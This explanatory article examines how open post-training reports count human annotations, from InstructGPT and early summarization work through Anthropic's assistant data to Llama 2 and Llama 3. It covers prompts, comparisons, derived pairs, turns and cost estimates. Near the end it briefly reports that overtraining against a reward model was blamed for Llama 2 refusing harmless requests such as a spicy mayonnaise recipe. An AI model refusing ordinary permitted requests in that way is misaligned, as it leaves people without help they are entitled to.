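# How many human annotations open post-training reports disclose, from InstructGPT to 2026

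## What reports count when they count human annotations

Developers usually build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, they train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. Post-training is all the training that follows, which teaches the model to follow instructions and behave as the developers want. For post-training, they hire people to write answers, choose between them and score them, and some developers publish figures for how much of this work they used.

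Reports count human annotations in different units. InstructGPT is the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Its paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), gives the sizes of the datasets in prompts, meaning requests to the model. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023), the paper on the chat models Meta released a year later, gives the size of its preference data in comparisons between two responses. The two figures can't be compared directly, because a count of requests is not a count of human judgments.

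### What people do at each step

Developers can pay people to write prompts or take them from users, and Ouyang and colleagues did both. Few customers were sending GPT-3 prompts that looked like instructions, so hired labelers wrote the prompts for the earliest models. They wrote arbitrary tasks, instructions with several worked examples, and tasks based on what applicants to OpenAI's waiting list had said they wanted to do. Later, most of the prompts for judging responses came from customers using OpenAI's online Playground. A *written prompt* is one request that a person composed for training. A bare total of "prompts" may mix these with requests from users, and it does not show how much labeling each prompt received.

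A *demonstration* is an answer that a person writes for a given prompt, and in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) developers train the model to reproduce such answers. Llama 2's annotators wrote both the prompt and the answer. A developer could count either answers or training examples, and the two counts can differ. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, had early labelers write an instruction with a few examples, then built several training examples from each instruction by sampling different sets of those examples. An SFT dataset can also contain annotations reused from public datasets and synthetic data, which a model wrote. Touvron and colleagues began with public instruction data before they turned to answers from their own vendors. So the size of an SFT dataset equals the number of new demonstrations only if people wrote every answer for that project.

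Then comes preference data. Telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, as Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook, points out, so developers show people several of the model's responses and ask which they prefer. People record this in a few ways:

- A *comparison* is one human judgment that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. The form may also ask how much better. Llama 2's annotators chose among four degrees, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". It is still one comparison.
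- A *ranking* is one person's ordering of several responses to the same prompt.
- A *rating* is a score for a single response, often on several attributes. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, gives the example of a 4 out of 5 for a sentence about Paris. A thumbs-up button collects ratings with only two values.

These kinds of annotation overlap in practice. InstructGPT's labelers gave each response a score from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content or gave harmful advice, and then ranked all the responses to the prompt. One prompt with four responses therefore produced four overall ratings, a set of yes-or-no labels for each response, and one ranking. Developers can also create preferences from ratings by pairing the highest-rated response to a prompt with a lower-rated one, even though nobody compared the two directly.

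An *edit* is a person's rewrite of a model's response. Edits are awkward to count because a developer can use each one twice, as a demonstration and as the preferred response in a comparison with the original.

Developers use the preference data to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. No annotator works at this step, but it explains why so many totals end up in pairs. The usual approach assumes that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

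P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point gap gives the higher-scored response about a 73% chance, and a two-point gap gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the dataset. The formula, as Lambert derives it in *Lecture 2*, needs one chosen and one rejected response each time, so a developer with rankings first converts them into pairs.

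In the last step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the model to give answers that score higher. People supply at most the prompts, so a prompt dataset can contain no human labels. Ouyang and colleagues list a dataset of customer prompts for this step alongside the datasets with demonstrations and rankings. Including its prompts in the total raises the count without adding any human annotation. Touvron and colleagues also used rejection sampling, a simpler procedure in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and then trains on the one the reward model scores highest. The selected answers look like SFT data even though the model wrote them.

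Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the chosen and rejected responses. *Life after DPO* (Lambert, 2024) uses "preference fine-tuning" for training with a reward model and for DPO. The difference matters little for counting, since a DPO dataset is also a list of pairs, which may come from people, rankings or another model. More recent pipelines add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* lists last in its outline of the field. Prompts for these tasks can also be used without human judgments.

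### From rankings to pairs

Two conversions change annotation totals the most, and the larger one turns rankings into pairs. When a labeler ranks K responses to one prompt, the ranking contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so two responses give 1 pair, four give 6, five give 10 and nine give 36. These are *derived pairs*, which a program computes from the ranking without the labeler judging each one separately.

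InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, so each prompt could yield 6 to 36 pairs. Knowing only the number of prompts and this range leaves a sixfold uncertainty in the number of pairs. These figures are also upper limits, because OpenAI encouraged labelers to mark responses of similar quality as tied and dropped tied pairs before training. A ranking of four responses with one tie gives 5 pairs instead of 6.

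The evidence suggests that the 36 pairs derived from a ranking of nine responses are worth less than 36 separate comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass, because each of a prompt's K responses appeared in as many as K − 1 pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats the whole ranking as one observation. It uses the Plackett-Luce model, in which a labeler picks the best response, then the best of the remainder, and so on, so a ranking of nine amounts to eight choices.

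*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) measures the effort behind a ranking by the number of comparisons needed to produce it, using a simulated annotator that sorts responses two at a time. A good sorting method needs at most 19 comparisons to order nine responses, about half of the 36 pairs the ranking yields. With the total number of comparisons fixed, collecting more responses per prompt helped when the reward model picked the best of several outputs, though the gain faded quickly if the total was small. It brought no significant advantage with PPO. Because the annotators were simulated, these results are only suggestive about people.

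Ouyang and colleagues chose ranking for its speed, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise describes ranking five responses as faster than labeling all ten pairs. Because ranking takes less work, a total that counts all ten derived pairs as separate comparisons overstates how much labeling people did.

### From conversations to turns

The other conversion applies to dialogue. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a crowdworker chats with the model and chooses between two possible responses at each model turn. The conversation continues from the chosen response. If the worker judges all four model turns in a conversation, it gives four comparisons. If the worker judges only the final turn, which Lambert describes as the normal case in real-world use, the same conversation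 gives one.

The number of comparisons equals the number of judged turns, however long the conversation is. A *turn-level example* is a training example that the developer cuts from one turn of a longer conversation, with all the earlier dialogue attached as context. Touvron and colleagues define a comparison as two responses that share a prompt and any previous dialogue, so their total need not match the number of conversations their annotators held. Dividing a comparison total by the average number of turns gives the number of conversations only if annotators judged every turn and the average covers whole conversations.

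Demonstrations raise the same problem. If a person writes all four of the assistant's answers in a conversation, the developer can store it as one example and train on every answer, store it as one example and train on only the last answer, or split it into four examples. The same four answers can therefore count as one example or four.

### One invented day, several totals

An imaginary team of annotators spends the morning writing 20 prompts and answering each one. Around midday they read four responses to each of 25 customer prompts, score every response, and rank the four without ties. In the afternoon they hold 10 four-turn conversations and choose between two responses at every turn. At the end of 5 of these conversations, they also rewrite the response they just chose.

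| What the developer counts | Total | How it adds up |
|---|---|---|
| Finished tasks | 55 | 20 prompts with answers + 25 ranking tasks + 10 conversations |
| Prompts that annotators wrote | 60 | 20 + (10 conversations × 4 messages) |
| Preference judgments | 65 | 25 rankings + 40 comparisons |
| Answers, scores and choices that people entered | 190 | 20 demonstrations + 100 ratings + 25 rankings + 40 comparisons + 5 edits |
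| Preference pairs for the reward model | 195 | 150 derived pairs + 40 comparisons + 5 pairs from edits |
| Training examples of every kind | 220 | 195 pairs + 20 demonstrations + 5 edits reused as demonstrations |

Every row accurately describes the same day, but the largest figure is four times the smallest. Small changes to the setup affect the totals very differently. If the midday group ranks nine responses per prompt, its 25 rankings produce 900 derived pairs and the bottom row rises to 970, while the number of tasks stays at 55. If the afternoon group judges only the last turn of each conversation, the preference pairs fall from 195 to 165, although people still write the same 40 messages. If the developer uses another 1,000 customer prompts for the RLHF step, "prompts used in post-training" rises by 1,000, although nobody on the team does any more work.

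### Why totals build up over months

Developers usually buy preference data in batches rather than all at once, because the data becomes less useful as the model changes. Annotators judge responses from a particular version of the model, and the reward model learns to score responses like those. Training then changes how the chatbot writes, so the reward model has to score text unlike anything it learned from. Touvron and colleagues warn that its accuracy can degrade quickly when this happens, so they collected new preferences on the latest Llama 2 chat model before each new round of tuning. Data collected this way is called "on-policy", where "policy" means the model in training.

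Llama 2's human annotations arrived weekly, in 14 batches. Bai and colleagues also updated their preference models and chatbots every week with new human feedback. InstructGPT was closer to a one-off collection, since most of its comparison data came from models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, and some came from later PPO models. Demonstrations go out of date much more slowly because a person writes them from scratch, so they don't depend on the current model's output.

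A published preference total is therefore usually a sum over rounds that are not interchangeable. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as six weeks of weekly deliveries, in which the early weeks are used for calibration and more of their data is discarded. A developer may thus have paid for well more data than it trained on. Touvron and colleagues also held back 1,000 examples from every batch to test their reward models. The judgments also get harder. As Llama 2's responses improved, annotators more often had to choose between two good answers, and the share of "negligibly better / unsure" verdicts rose from batch to batch. A comparison from the last week counts the same as one from the first, but it probably gives the reward model less information.

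## 2019 to 2022: the first published counts, from summarization to InstructGPT

The first counts come from experiments on narrow tasks. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2, one of the company's early language models, on four of them. Two tasks were to continue a passage from a book, either in a happy tone or with vivid physical detail. The other two were to summarize news articles or Reddit posts. The team reported good results on the continuations with only 5,000 "comparisons" and used 60,000 for the summaries. Most later papers use "comparison" to mean a choice between two responses, but Ziegler and colleagues used it differently.

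### What 60,000 comparisons meant in 2019

Labelers at Scale AI, a data-labeling company, read a prompt with four candidate texts and picked the best, and each choice counted as one label. Long posts take time to read, so showing four texts at once got more out of each reading. Each label implies that the winner beat each of the other three texts, so a developer could derive 180,000 pairs from 60,000 labels. Ziegler and colleagues didn't do this, because their reward model learned from each four-way choice as a whole.

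The 60,000 labels also include repeats, because the team sent 5% of the questions to five different labelers to measure how often people agreed, and counted every answer. That averages 1.2 labels per question, so the 60,000 labels cover about 50,000 different sets of four summaries.

This total includes labels that were also used for evaluation. During training, labelers regularly judged sets that mixed two texts from the original model with two from the current one. The team used these judgments to track progress, then added them to the reward model's training data. The total excludes the final evaluation, in which three people compared each pair of systems on each of 1,024 articles, or 3,072 judgments per pair. The summarization results cover eleven pairs of systems on two datasets, or 67,584 judgments (11 × 2 × 3,072), which is more than the number of labels used to train any one of the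 models.

Each total also describes a single training run. The 60,000-label models for news and for Reddit needed separate labels, so the project collected at least 120,000 for summaries alone. Scale AI mixed in test questions with known answers and removed freelancers who did badly on them. Ziegler and colleagues left the test answers and the discarded work out of their counts, and warned that in a short run the excluded work can easily exceed the labels the model trains on.

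More labels did not clearly produce better models. On the continuation tasks, 5,000 labels did about as well as 20,000. On Reddit posts, people preferred the 60,000-label model to the 30,000-label model only 40% of the time, although the team suspected this result was noise. The summarizers mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labelers liked this, perhaps because copied sentences are quick to check. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that data quality was limiting their results.

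### 64,832 pairs, usually with one label each

A year later, several of the same people paid more attention to the labelers in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They hired people through Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge, trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. They thanked 36 contractors by name, so the team had at least 36 people. Their survey of the labelers received 21 responses.

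They released 64,832 "summary comparisons" on Reddit posts. Here a comparison has the meaning that later became standard: a labeler reads a post and two summaries and marks, on a nine-point scale, which summary is better and how confident they are. The number is a cumulative total. The team sent out summaries in batches, and each new reward model trained on every label so far. Adding up the label counts they list for each reward model gives this history:

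| Reward model | Labels it trained on | New since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 10,790 |
| Second | 41,914 | 31,124 |
| Third | 47,145 | 5,231 |
| Final | 64,709 | 17,564 |

The last row is 123 short of the published total, a gap too small to matter. Adding up the "labels it trained on" column gives 164,558, but that sum counts the first batch four times.

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison, though they knew that a single label was less reliable. Where they had three labels for the same comparison, the majority answer agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, against 72% for a single label. With three labels each, the same budget would have covered only about 21,600 comparisons, and they chose to cover more. Each doubling of the data between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%.

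The supervised dataset was larger and needed no new annotation, because Reddit users often end a long post with their own short summary. The team used a filtered set of 123,169 such posts and held out about 5% for validation. In about 28,200 of the comparisons, paid labelers judged a Reddit user's summary against a model's.

The 64,832 figure excludes evaluation data, for which labelers compared summaries from the finished models and scored others from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. During the main collection, labelers also wrote their interpretation of each summary before seeing the post, which helped them spot ambiguity. The figure excludes these notes too. The team reported that the training set took "thousands of labeler hours".

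In 2021 OpenAI also collected demonstrations and comparisons for WebGPT, a model that answers questions by searching the web. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of the public documentation for six model families, reports that OpenAI released 16,900 comparisons from the project. That count excludes the demonstrations, and OpenAI may have collected more comparisons than it released.

### The ten numbers in InstructGPT's appendix

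InstructGPT extended this work from single tasks to whatever customers asked for. Ouyang and colleagues published its dataset sizes, counted in prompts, in an appendix table with ten entries. The table below adds the totals and the last column, based on their description of each step.

| Dataset | Split | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | Total | What people did for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
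| SFT | Training | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | Wrote an answer |
| SFT | Validation | 1,550 | 103 | 1,653 | Wrote an answer |
| Reward model | Training | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | Ranked 4 to 9 responses |
| Reward model | Validation | 3,488 | 14,399 | 17,887 | Ranked 4 to 9 responses |
| PPO | Training | none | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |
| PPO | Validation | none | 16,185 | 16,185 | Nothing |

The main text rounds the training figures to 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts. These total 77,000, but the 31,000 PPO prompts have no human labels. All ten entries add up to 112,801 prompts, 42% of which are PPO prompts. Ouyang and colleagues mention "110k datapoints" in a passage about languages, which a reader could easily mistake for a count of annotations.

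People also labeled the validation prompts, which were used to check the reward model and made up over a third of the ranked prompts (17,887 of 51,094). An estimate of how much labeling OpenAI bought should therefore start from all 51,094 rankings, although the reward model learned from only 33,207 of them.

About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI did this work, averaging roughly 1,280 rankings each on top of the demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small so they could talk to everyone regularly. To limit cost, most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each. The contractors also judged the finished models on a separate test set of 3,196 prompts, from customers whose prompts did not appear in training. A second group of labelers, who had produced no training data, repeated some of this evaluation to check whether the results held for other people. The ten entries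 exclude these evaluation judgments.

### Customers wrote prompts, contractors judged the answers

The table's "source" column records whether each prompt came from a "labeler" or a "customer", but it can be misread as showing who did the labeling. Chalkidis adds the training and validation rows and counts preference data for about 10,000 prompts from hired labelers and about 41,000 from OpenAI customers. He then finds it unclear how OpenAI could have collected preferences from customers who had no guidelines or training.

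Ouyang and colleagues explain that the column in the table records whether contractors wrote the prompt or it came in through OpenAI's service. They hired the contractors to produce both the demonstrations and the comparisons, and they worry that a labeler might misread what a customer wanted, since someone else had written the request. All 51,094 rankings therefore come from contractors, including the 40,983 for customer prompts.

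The same column shows that labelers wrote 89% of the SFT training prompts, while customers supplied 80% of the reward model's training prompts and all of the PPO prompts.

### Why 12,725 demonstrations are not 12,725 separate pieces of writing

Many of the labeler prompts began as templates that contractors wrote early on, each an instruction with worked examples. Ouyang and colleagues turned a template with K examples into K training items, each with one example as the question to answer and the other K − 1 as context.

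Suppose a contractor wrote an instruction to give the sentiment of a tweet, along with eight tweets and the right answer for each. The SFT total counts this as eight training items, although the contractor wrote only one instruction. All eight items contain that instruction and the same eight tweets. Each ends with the answer for a different tweet, which may be the single word "Positive".

The lengths in the appendix fit this picture. Across training and validation, labeler prompts average 437 tokens and their answers only 38. Half of those answers are 18 tokens or shorter, about a sentence. Customer prompts average 153 tokens and their answers 88. Multiplying the average answer lengths by the number of items gives about 490,000 tokens of answers to labeler prompts and 135,000 to customer prompts. Customer prompts make up 11% of the demonstrations but about 22% of the text that people wrote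 as answers.

Ouyang and colleagues don't report how many of the 11,295 items came from templates or how many examples each template had, so readers can't calculate the number of instructions from the total. The 13,000 figure is best read as a count of training items that exceeds the number of separate writing tasks.

### How many pairs 33,207 prompts produced

For the ranking data, by contrast, the published number is much smaller than the number of training pairs. The table below shows how many pairs the 33,207 training prompts would yield if labelers had ranked the same number of responses for each.

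| Responses ranked per prompt | Pairs per ranking | Responses people read | Derived pairs before dropping ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 132,828 | 199,242 |
| 5 | 10 | 166,035 | 332,070 |
| 6 | 15 | 199,242 | 498,105 |
| 7 | 21 | 232,449 | 697,347 |
| 8 | 28 | 265,656 | 929,796 |
| 9 | 36 | 298,863 | 1,195,452 |

The number of ranked pairs is between 199,242 and 1,195,452, minus the tied pairs. Ouyang and colleagues describe it as "an order of magnitude larger than the number of prompts". Ten times the 33,207 prompts is 332,070 pairs, which matches rankings of five responses per prompt. The phrase could also describe rankings of six or seven, so the total is probably in the low or middle hundreds of thousands.

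The "responses people read" column is a better guide to labor than the derived pairs, because it only slightly more than doubles from top to bottom while the pairs grow sixfold. The 64,832 comparisons in the 2020 summarization data required people to read 129,664 summaries. By this measure, InstructGPT's ranking data was larger, though the two may have been close if most rankings had four responses. Comparing InstructGPT's 33,207 prompts directly with the 64,832 comparisons would wrongly suggest that OpenAI had halved its preference data.

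### Anthropic's comparisons, a rule of thumb and GPT-4

The annotations for Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless assistant, which Bai and colleagues described in 2022, have a simpler unit, the choice between two responses. According to Chalkidis, Anthropic published about 160,000 of these comparisons. Workers picked the better response in the helpfulness task, and in a separate harmlessness task they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response.

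Anthropic recruited the workers, all in the United States, first from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where it favored those who did the most work, and later from Upwork as well. Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons in which the worker had only the weakest available preference, so the workers made more choices than the training data contains. The reward models had already trained on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. Those comparisons came from signals such as user votes, not hired annotators, so they belong in a separate total.

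Under a later rule of thumb, this kind of training needs about 10,000 instructions with answers and 100,000 preferences. The 10,000 is close to InstructGPT's 12,725 SFT items, with the caveat about templates. The 100,000 doesn't match any InstructGPT count. It is three times the number of ranked prompts and about half the smallest possible number of derived pairs. It makes more sense as a labor estimate, since people who compare 100,000 pairs read 200,000 responses, which is within InstructGPT's range of 132,828 to 298,863. It also lies between the 64,832 comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues and the 160,000 from Anthropic. The rule holds up as an order of magnitude, but a developer who took it to mean 100,000 rankings would buy about three times as many as OpenAI trained on.

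OpenAI stopped publishing such figures with GPT-4. According to Chalkidis's summary, the 2023 report on the model says that OpenAI collected "additional labeled comparison data" to train its reward models, but it gives no amount and refers to earlier work for the labeling process. OpenAI also added synthetic comparisons to discourage the model from inventing facts that were missing from a text it had been given. Any total for GPT-4's preference data would therefore have to be split into human and synthetic labels, and Chalkidis found neither number in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 or later models.

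## 2023 and 2024: Meta's counts for Llama 2 and Llama 3

When Meta released the Llama 2 chat models later in 2023, it disclosed much more about its human data than OpenAI had for GPT-4. The Llama 2 paper gives exact totals for written answers and comparisons, and includes a table of comparisons by weekly batch. In 2024 Meta published a far larger figure in Llama 3's model card, a page of basic facts published with a model, but didn't define the unit.

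### Why Llama 2's annotators stopped at 27,540 answers

Annotators wrote 27,540 demonstrations for Llama 2, each made up of a request and an answer. Touvron and colleagues print one that pairs a request for a poem about the first ten chemical elements, with one line per element, with the poem itself. Because annotators wrote both the request and the answer, the total should be close to the number of separate writing tasks, unlike InstructGPT's count of 12,725, which templates inflated.

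The team used these demonstrations in place of millions of third-party examples, many of which lacked variety and quality, particularly for dialogue. Results improved notably when it trained on fewer, better examples from its own vendors.

To check the quality of the annotations, the team compared the annotators' answers on 180 examples with answers from the fine-tuned model. To its surprise, the model's answers were often competitive with the handwritten ones, which suggested moving more of the annotation effort to preference comparisons.

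This is weak evidence for any general ceiling. The check covered the equivalent of 0.7% of the demonstrations, and Touvron and colleagues don't say how often the model's answers were as good as the demonstrations, or report results for models trained on half or twice as many. The 27,540 figure reflects one team's judgment that its annotators' time was better spent comparing answers.

They explain that decision by noting that people write very differently, so a model that imitates them learns from poor answers as well as good ones, and its quality is limited by the skill of the best writers. Annotators are arguably more consistent when they compare two answers, and comparisons aren't limited by how well they write. The team saw this in its safety data, where the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's. It collected only a few thousand safety demonstrations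 before switching entirely to comparisons.

Annotators had to pass four tests. One covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Another had 42 questions, many on sensitive topics, and required applicants to agree with Meta's criteria at least 80% of the time. Applicants also graded answers in a 31-question test and wrote responses to at least 6 of 18 prompts. Content managers then reviewed the annotations, fixing small errors and rejecting answers that needed major changes. The paper doesn't specify whether the 27,540 includes rejected answers, so annotators may have written more than the published total. It is also unclear whether the total includes a special set of 1,000 examples about dates, with questions like how long ago Barack Obama became president.

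### 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 batches

For the preference data, annotators wrote the prompts themselves, and the two responses came from different versions of the model so that they would differ more. Touvron and colleagues preferred pairs to longer rankings because pairs allow a greater variety of prompts. An annotator with time to read 12 responses can cover six prompts with two responses each, but only three with four each.

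The comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches:

| Batch | Comparisons | Running total | Average turns per dialogue | Average tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 159.3 |
| 2 | 17,072 | 22,633 | 4.0 | 170.7 |
| 3 | 30,146 | 52,779 | 3.9 | 195.5 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 88,985 | 3.9 | 182.9 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 138,360 | 3.7 | 163.1 |
| 6 | 57,746 | 196,106 | 4.1 | 198.1 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 280,494 | 3.9 | 210.0 |
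| 8 | 95,235 | 375,729 | 3.6 | 212.1 |
| 9 | 127,235 | 502,964 | 3.6 | 214.8 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 639,693 | 3.7 | 230.2 |
| 11 | 136,868 | 776,561 | 3.8 | 251.1 |
| 12 | 181,293 | 957,854 | 3.9 | 250.9 |
| 13 | 210,881 | 1,168,735 | 4.2 | 255.6 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 | 4.3 | 258.9 |

Each batch is larger than the one before it, because Meta kept adding annotators and they worked faster with practice. The first seven batches contain 20% of the comparisons, and the last three contain 45%.

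The work per comparison grew too. The last batch had 45 times as many comparisons as the first but about 73 times as much response text to read, because the responses had become longer. The responses in all 14 batches total roughly 664 million tokens. The prompts also became harder, since Meta asked annotators to start with simple requests and move on to more complex ones.

The average dialogue has 3.9 turns. If annotators judged every turn, the total would come from about 364,000 conversations, and if they judged only one turn in each, it would come from 1,418,091. An average prompt and response together have 265.5 tokens, while the average training example, which includes the earlier dialogue, has 798.5, or about three turns of text. If annotators had judged only the last turn, the average example should contain all 3.9 turns, or about 1,035 tokens. If they had judged every turn and all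 conversations were equally long, it should have about 650. The actual average would fit annotators who judged most turns in conversations of uneven length. This estimate is rough because it assumes that earlier messages are about as long as later ones.

The total combines helpfulness and safety comparisons, and the batch table doesn't separate them. For safety, annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers and then chose the safer response. The dataset leaves out any pair in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. Touvron and colleagues also describe an experiment with about 0.9 million helpfulness samples and up to 0.1 million safety samples, but these are examples for tuning the chat model itself, so they can't be used to divide the 1.4 million comparisons.

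Evaluation also required separate annotations. Three annotators judged each pair of responses when Meta compared its chat models with five competitors, including ChatGPT. The prompt counts for the five comparisons add up to 18,579, which means at least 55,737 more judgments. Other annotators rated responses to about 2,000 prompts for safety.

### A cost estimate that confused prompts with turns

In *Llama 2 follow-up*, a post on his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert lowered his estimate of what Meta paid for this data from around $20 million to about $8 million. He had "missed a dividing factor from prompts vs. turns", with four turns per prompt.

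Suppose a vendor charges $20 for a conversation with four judged turns. A developer who buys 1,000 conversations pays $20,000 and receives 4,000 comparisons. Someone who knows only the number of comparisons and multiplies it by the price of a conversation will mistakenly estimate $80,000.

Dividing the old figure by four would give $5 million, not $8 million, so Lambert must have changed something else too, but he doesn't explain what in the post. At $8 million, each comparison would cost about $5.64, or about $22 for a whole conversation if annotators judged all 3.9 turns. Lambert expected the whole project to cost between $20 million and $45 million. These are an outsider's estimates of Meta's spending, so they are useful mainly for their order of magnitude.

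### The public comparisons Meta added

Meta also trained its reward models on existing public datasets, which were useful before enough new comparisons had arrived. Touvron and colleagues kept using them afterwards because they saw no harm from the older data and thought the variety might stop the chatbot from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

| Public dataset | Comparisons in Meta's count |
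|---|---|
| StackExchange | 1,038,480 |
| OpenAI Summarize | 176,625 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 122,387 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 74,882 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 43,966 |
| Synthetic GPT-J | 33,139 |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 13,333 |
| Total | 1,502,812 |

These reused comparisons slightly outnumber the new ones. The two groups add up to 2,920,903, but the paper gives a total of 2,919,326. The difference of 1,577 is too small to change any conclusion. Meta collected less than half of the 2.9 million comparisons, so the total is not a count of human annotations collected for Llama 2. StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, accounts for 69% of the public comparisons, and the GPT-J set is synthetic.

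The same dataset can also have different sizes in different papers. Stiennon and colleagues reported 64,832 comparisons for their summarization work, while Meta counts 176,625 in the public release, possibly because the release includes comparisons from evaluation that the smaller number excludes. For WebGPT, Meta's count is 13,333, lower than the 16,900 in Chalkidis's survey. Meta may have filtered the data or used only part of it. Anyone adding up human annotations across several reports should take each dataset's size from one source and count it only once.

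Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because a single model struggled to learn both. Neither trained on all 2.9 million comparisons. The helpfulness model used all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons plus an equal amount of other data, sampled from Meta's safety comparisons and the public sets. The safety model used all of Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data, with 10% helpfulness data mixed in.

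### More comparisons kept improving the reward model

To test whether all this data was worth collecting, Touvron and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes on increasing amounts of the weekly data. They measured accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the annotator's chosen response higher. Guessing would score 50%. Larger models did better with similar amounts of data, and accuracy was still rising at the largest amount, so the team concluded that more annotation would bring more improvement.

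This result fits the earlier summarization work, in which each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1%. But the Llama 2 team added data in the order it arrived, and the later batches were larger, with harder prompts and with responses from newer models. So we can't tell from the curve how much of the gain came from more comparisons and how much came from more recent ones.

The helpfulness model's accuracy also depended heavily on how different the two responses were. It agreed with annotators on 63.2% of helpfulness pairs overall, but on 80.7% of those they had marked "significantly better" and only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better / unsure", which is barely above chance. A reward model would probably learn much less from a million comparisons between nearly equal responses than from a million clear choices.

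Meta tried to use these degrees of preference in training as well. The team subtracted a margin, m, from the gap between the two scores in the usual loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

In one version, the margin m was 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better / unsure", so a stronger preference required a larger gap between the scores. Average accuracy rose only from 62.5% to 63.0%, so recording the strength of each preference helped a little.

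Touvron and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, a better reward model leads directly to a better chatbot. However, Lambert writes in Interconnects that reward models reach only 65–75% accuracy on held-out data, so a developer can train a chatbot against one for too long. The chatbot then overdoes whatever the reward model scores highly. Many people blamed this for Llama 2's refusals of harmless requests, such as how to make spicy mayonnaise. More comparisons can make the reward model more accurate, but the developer still has to work out when to stop training.

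### "Over 10M human-annotated examples"

Meta released Llama 3 on April 18, 2024. On the model card, Meta says that the fine-tuning data includes public instruction datasets "as well as over 10M human-annotated examples", but doesn't define "example" in its description of the training data. In its launch post from the same day, Meta (2024) gives no count. It lists SFT, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO as the training methods and mentions "preference rankings", without saying whether annotators compared two responses or ordered several.

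The best clue to what Meta's 10 million figure for Llama 3 covers is an almost identical sentence in the Llama 2 model card, which gives the count as "over one million new human-annotated examples". The Llama 2 paper reports 1,418,091 comparisons and 27,540 demonstrations, which add up to 1,445,631, so the phrase covered both. About 98% were comparisons. If Meta used the phrase in the same way a year later, most of the 10 million are comparisons too.

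The Llama 2 paper also uses "example" in its tables to mean a prompt with one response, which is the reward model's input, so each comparison contains two examples. By that definition Llama 2 had over 2.8 million examples, and Meta would more naturally have written "over two million" on the card. This makes it more likely, but doesn't prove, that both cards count comparisons. The table below shows how much the definition matters, assuming that the whole 10 million is preference data and that annotators judged four turns per conversation.

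| If one "example" is | Comparisons | Responses judged | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt with one response | 5 million | 10 million | 1.25 million |
| One comparison | 10 million | 20 million | 2.5 million |
| One whole conversation | 40 million | 80 million | 10 million |

The lowest and highest readings differ by a factor of eight. The middle row is the most plausible, given the Llama 2 card.

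Meta's model card for Llama 2 also described the examples as "new", a word the Llama 3 card omits. The 10 million might therefore include the 1.4 million comparisons from Llama 2, in which case Meta would have collected about 8.6 million since then. The omission may also be just a change of wording.

### What percentages can and can't show

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024) describes Meta's post-training in much more detail, but it reports its SFT data and the human preference data from six rounds of post-training only as shares, without totals. The table below shows both sets of shares. The last column weights each SFT category by its average length.

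| Category | Share of preference data | Share of SFT examples | Approximate share of SFT tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 81.99% | 52.66% | 61% |
| Code | 6.93% | 14.89% | 13% |
| Multilingual | 5.19% | 3.01% | 2% |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.89% | 21.19% | 17% |
| Exam-like | none listed | 8.14% | 3% |
| Long context | none listed | 0.11% | 5% |

The percentages show that annotators produced about 12 general English comparisons for every coding comparison and about 16 for every multilingual one, but not how many they produced in total. Both 10,000 comparisons and 10 million comparisons could have exactly this breakdown. The count for any one category would be enough to calculate all the others.

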